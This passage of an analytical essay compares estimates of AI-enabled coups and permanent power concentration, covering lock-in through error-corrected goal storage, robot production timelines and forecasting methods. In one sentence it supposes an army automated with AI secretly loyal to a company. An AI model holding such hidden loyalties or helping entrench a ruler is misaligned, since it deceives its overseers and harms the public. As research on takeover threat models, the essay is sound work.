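Estimates of how long a secure regime could last far exceed anything in the history of coups. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in a series of essays that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called the main discussion of this idea "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

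Riedel later co-wrote a much fuller argument, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). It argues that human-level AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and would allow AI-run institutions to pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The argument depends partly on how computers store information. People forget, change their minds and die, but a computer can keep many copies of a file and repair any copy that differs from the rest. Suppose an institution stores its goals in three places, compares the copies once a year, and corrects each bit (a single 0 or 1) by majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted that year, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupted is about three in a million. With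 21 copies, the majority vote fails only if at least 11 are corrupted, and the chance of that is below one in 10^27. Even a file of a billion bits would have less than a one in a million chance of any uncorrected error in a trillion years.

Independent errors are a strong assumption, since a war could destroy every copy at once. Even if the file never changed, some system would have to read the goals and apply them to situations nobody foresaw, and its interpretation could drift. Finnveden and colleagues consider ways to prevent such drift, including an extreme version in which the institution forbids any reasoning that might lead it to change its values.

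The main political condition is that the institution already dominates the world. They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself. By then the consolidation period would be long over. They argue only that such a regime is feasible and don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

At a reversal rate of 0.3 a year, a new ruler has about a 50 percent chance of lasting two years and four months. For an even chance of lasting a century, the rate would have to fall to about 0.007 a year. For a million years, it would have to fall to about 0.0000007, more than 400,000 times lower than the starting rate. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the rate could become that low, but how long it would take to fall is a separate question.

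In its overview, 80,000 Hours is much more sceptical about permanent dictatorship. It puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever, below 1 percent over roughly the next century. The calculation includes a 5 percent chance that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench their rule in this way would succeed, so the other probabilities must multiply to less than 20 percent. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation highly simplified and is unsure of all the numbers.

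The overview gives three reasons why totalitarian regimes have fallen so far: outside enemies, internal resistance, and problems of succession. Consolidation deals mainly with internal resistance. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve, but foreign armies ended both regimes, so a short-lived regime may still have become secure against its own people very quickly. North Korea's Kim family has held power since 1948 by also keeping off foreign enemies and managing two successions.

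Caplan's estimate of 5 percent is closer to the one from 80,000 Hours than it looks. If the risk were spread evenly over the next ten centuries, it would be about 0.5 percent a century. The two estimates still describe somewhat different events, because Caplan's is for a government that rules the whole world and needs to last only a thousand years.

The 80,000 Hours estimate of less than 1 percent and Torges's 23 percent are also closer than they seem. Torges counts any small group that can't be removed, including one that rules mildly, and assumes superintelligence and solved alignment. Accounting for the chance that those assumptions fail, with the same invented odds as before, lowers 23 percent to about 9 percent. If one in five of these groups then chose totalitarian rule and made it last, the result would be about 2 percent. That is still at least twice the 80,000 Hours figure, so some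 disagreement would remain, probably about how well the rest of the world could resist. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects people to try hard to stop such a regime.

### Which assumptions drive the answers

| Estimate | What it measures | Figure | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torges | Chance that fewer than 25 people control the future | About 23% | Whether one country can dominate the others |
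| Davidson | Chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years | About 10% | How few people control the best AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Time from a hidden seizure to secure control | At most about 2.5 years | The speed of AI progress and robot production |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | How long a dominant institution could last | Millions to trillions of years | The absence of strong rivals |
| Caplan | Chance that a totalitarian world government arises and lasts | 5% in 1,000 years | Whether a world government forms |
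| 80,000 Hours | Chance of stable totalitarianism | Below 1% in about a century | How well others resist |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. At that speed, Acheampong's six and a half insecure years would pass in about eight months. But people deciding whether to join a strike or a counter-coup can't speed up, so the faster pace would hurt the opposition more than a ruler whose work AI could do.

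Torges expects autocracies to do better if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because industrial and state capacity would then matter more. A slow transition could therefore make an autocrat more likely to end up in control, even if it gave people more time to resist a coup in a democracy.

The number of leading projects matters because a coup is easier to resist when the opposition has AI almost as good as the ruler's. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. A lead that short could still amount to exclusive access if AI research sped up. With a tenfold speedup, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at the earlier pace. The projects would also have to remain independent, because a president who could order all three companies to obey would face no rival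 AI at home.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the result depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the growth in AI capabilities is. It treats a private company as the least likely kind of organization to dominate the world because, much as Torges argues, the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor it. This reasoning is weaker if the government automates its army with AI that is secretly loyal to the company.

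Foreign rivals strongly affect estimates of world control, but they matter less for consolidation at home unless they arm the opposition or cut off the ruler's supplies. In a forum discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter points out that AI must already be very capable before anyone can use it for a coup. If the country also has a big lead over its rivals, its new ruler might soon be able to end the international race. In a close race, the ruler might not be able to do this, and would have to watch for foreign attacks while still trying to win over the army. The ruler might also need to keep experienced commanders whom it would be safer to dismiss.

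The length of the consolidation period depends most on robots. The race ending requires a robot economy that can do without people within about two and a half years. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes about five years at two doublings a year, but fifteen months at eight. People who agree on everything about AI software could therefore still disagree by years about when a ruler could do without human soldiers and workers. *AGI and Lock-in* largely avoids this problem, because an institution that already dominates the world can take decades to build its machines.

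### What would narrow the range

Forecasters could estimate the consolidation period indirectly by giving two probabilities for the same country and dates: the chance that someone seizes power, and the chance that someone seizes power and opponents at home never remove them. If these were 10 percent and 8 percent, the forecasters would expect four in five usurpers to survive. That implies a consolidation period of about nine months at a reversal rate of 0.3 a year, but less than a month at a rate of 3 a year. Forecasters would therefore also have to estimate how likely a new ruler is to fall within a set time, such as the first thirty days.

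Svolik's records of authoritarian leaders could help estimate that last number by showing how quickly the danger of removal falls after a seizure of power. Researchers could compare rulers who inherited an effective secret police or good population records with those who had neither. If the danger fell much faster for the better-equipped rulers, that would support the view that AI can shorten the period. If it fell at about the same pace in both groups, the slow part would more likely be winning over colleagues and commanders. Rulers with a strong secret police also tend to have other advantages, which the comparison would need to take into account.

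Wargames could be more informative if they began on the morning after a coup. One team could play the new ruler and another the governors, judges, officers and unions. Referees could vary how many robots the ruler has and whether the opposition can use the same AI. Players would probably resist more bravely than real officers, because they know nobody will shoot them. But comparing a game with 1,000 robots to one with 100,000 could still be useful, because the players would be equally brave in both.

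Researchers can also track the gap between the leading AI projects, particularly whether it grows as AI does more of the research. They can track the share of soldiers and police that machines could replace, and how fast factories could increase it. A widening gap would mostly raise estimates of the chance that a small group takes control. Fast growth in capable robots would do more to shorten estimates of the consolidation period, provided the new ruler could command them.
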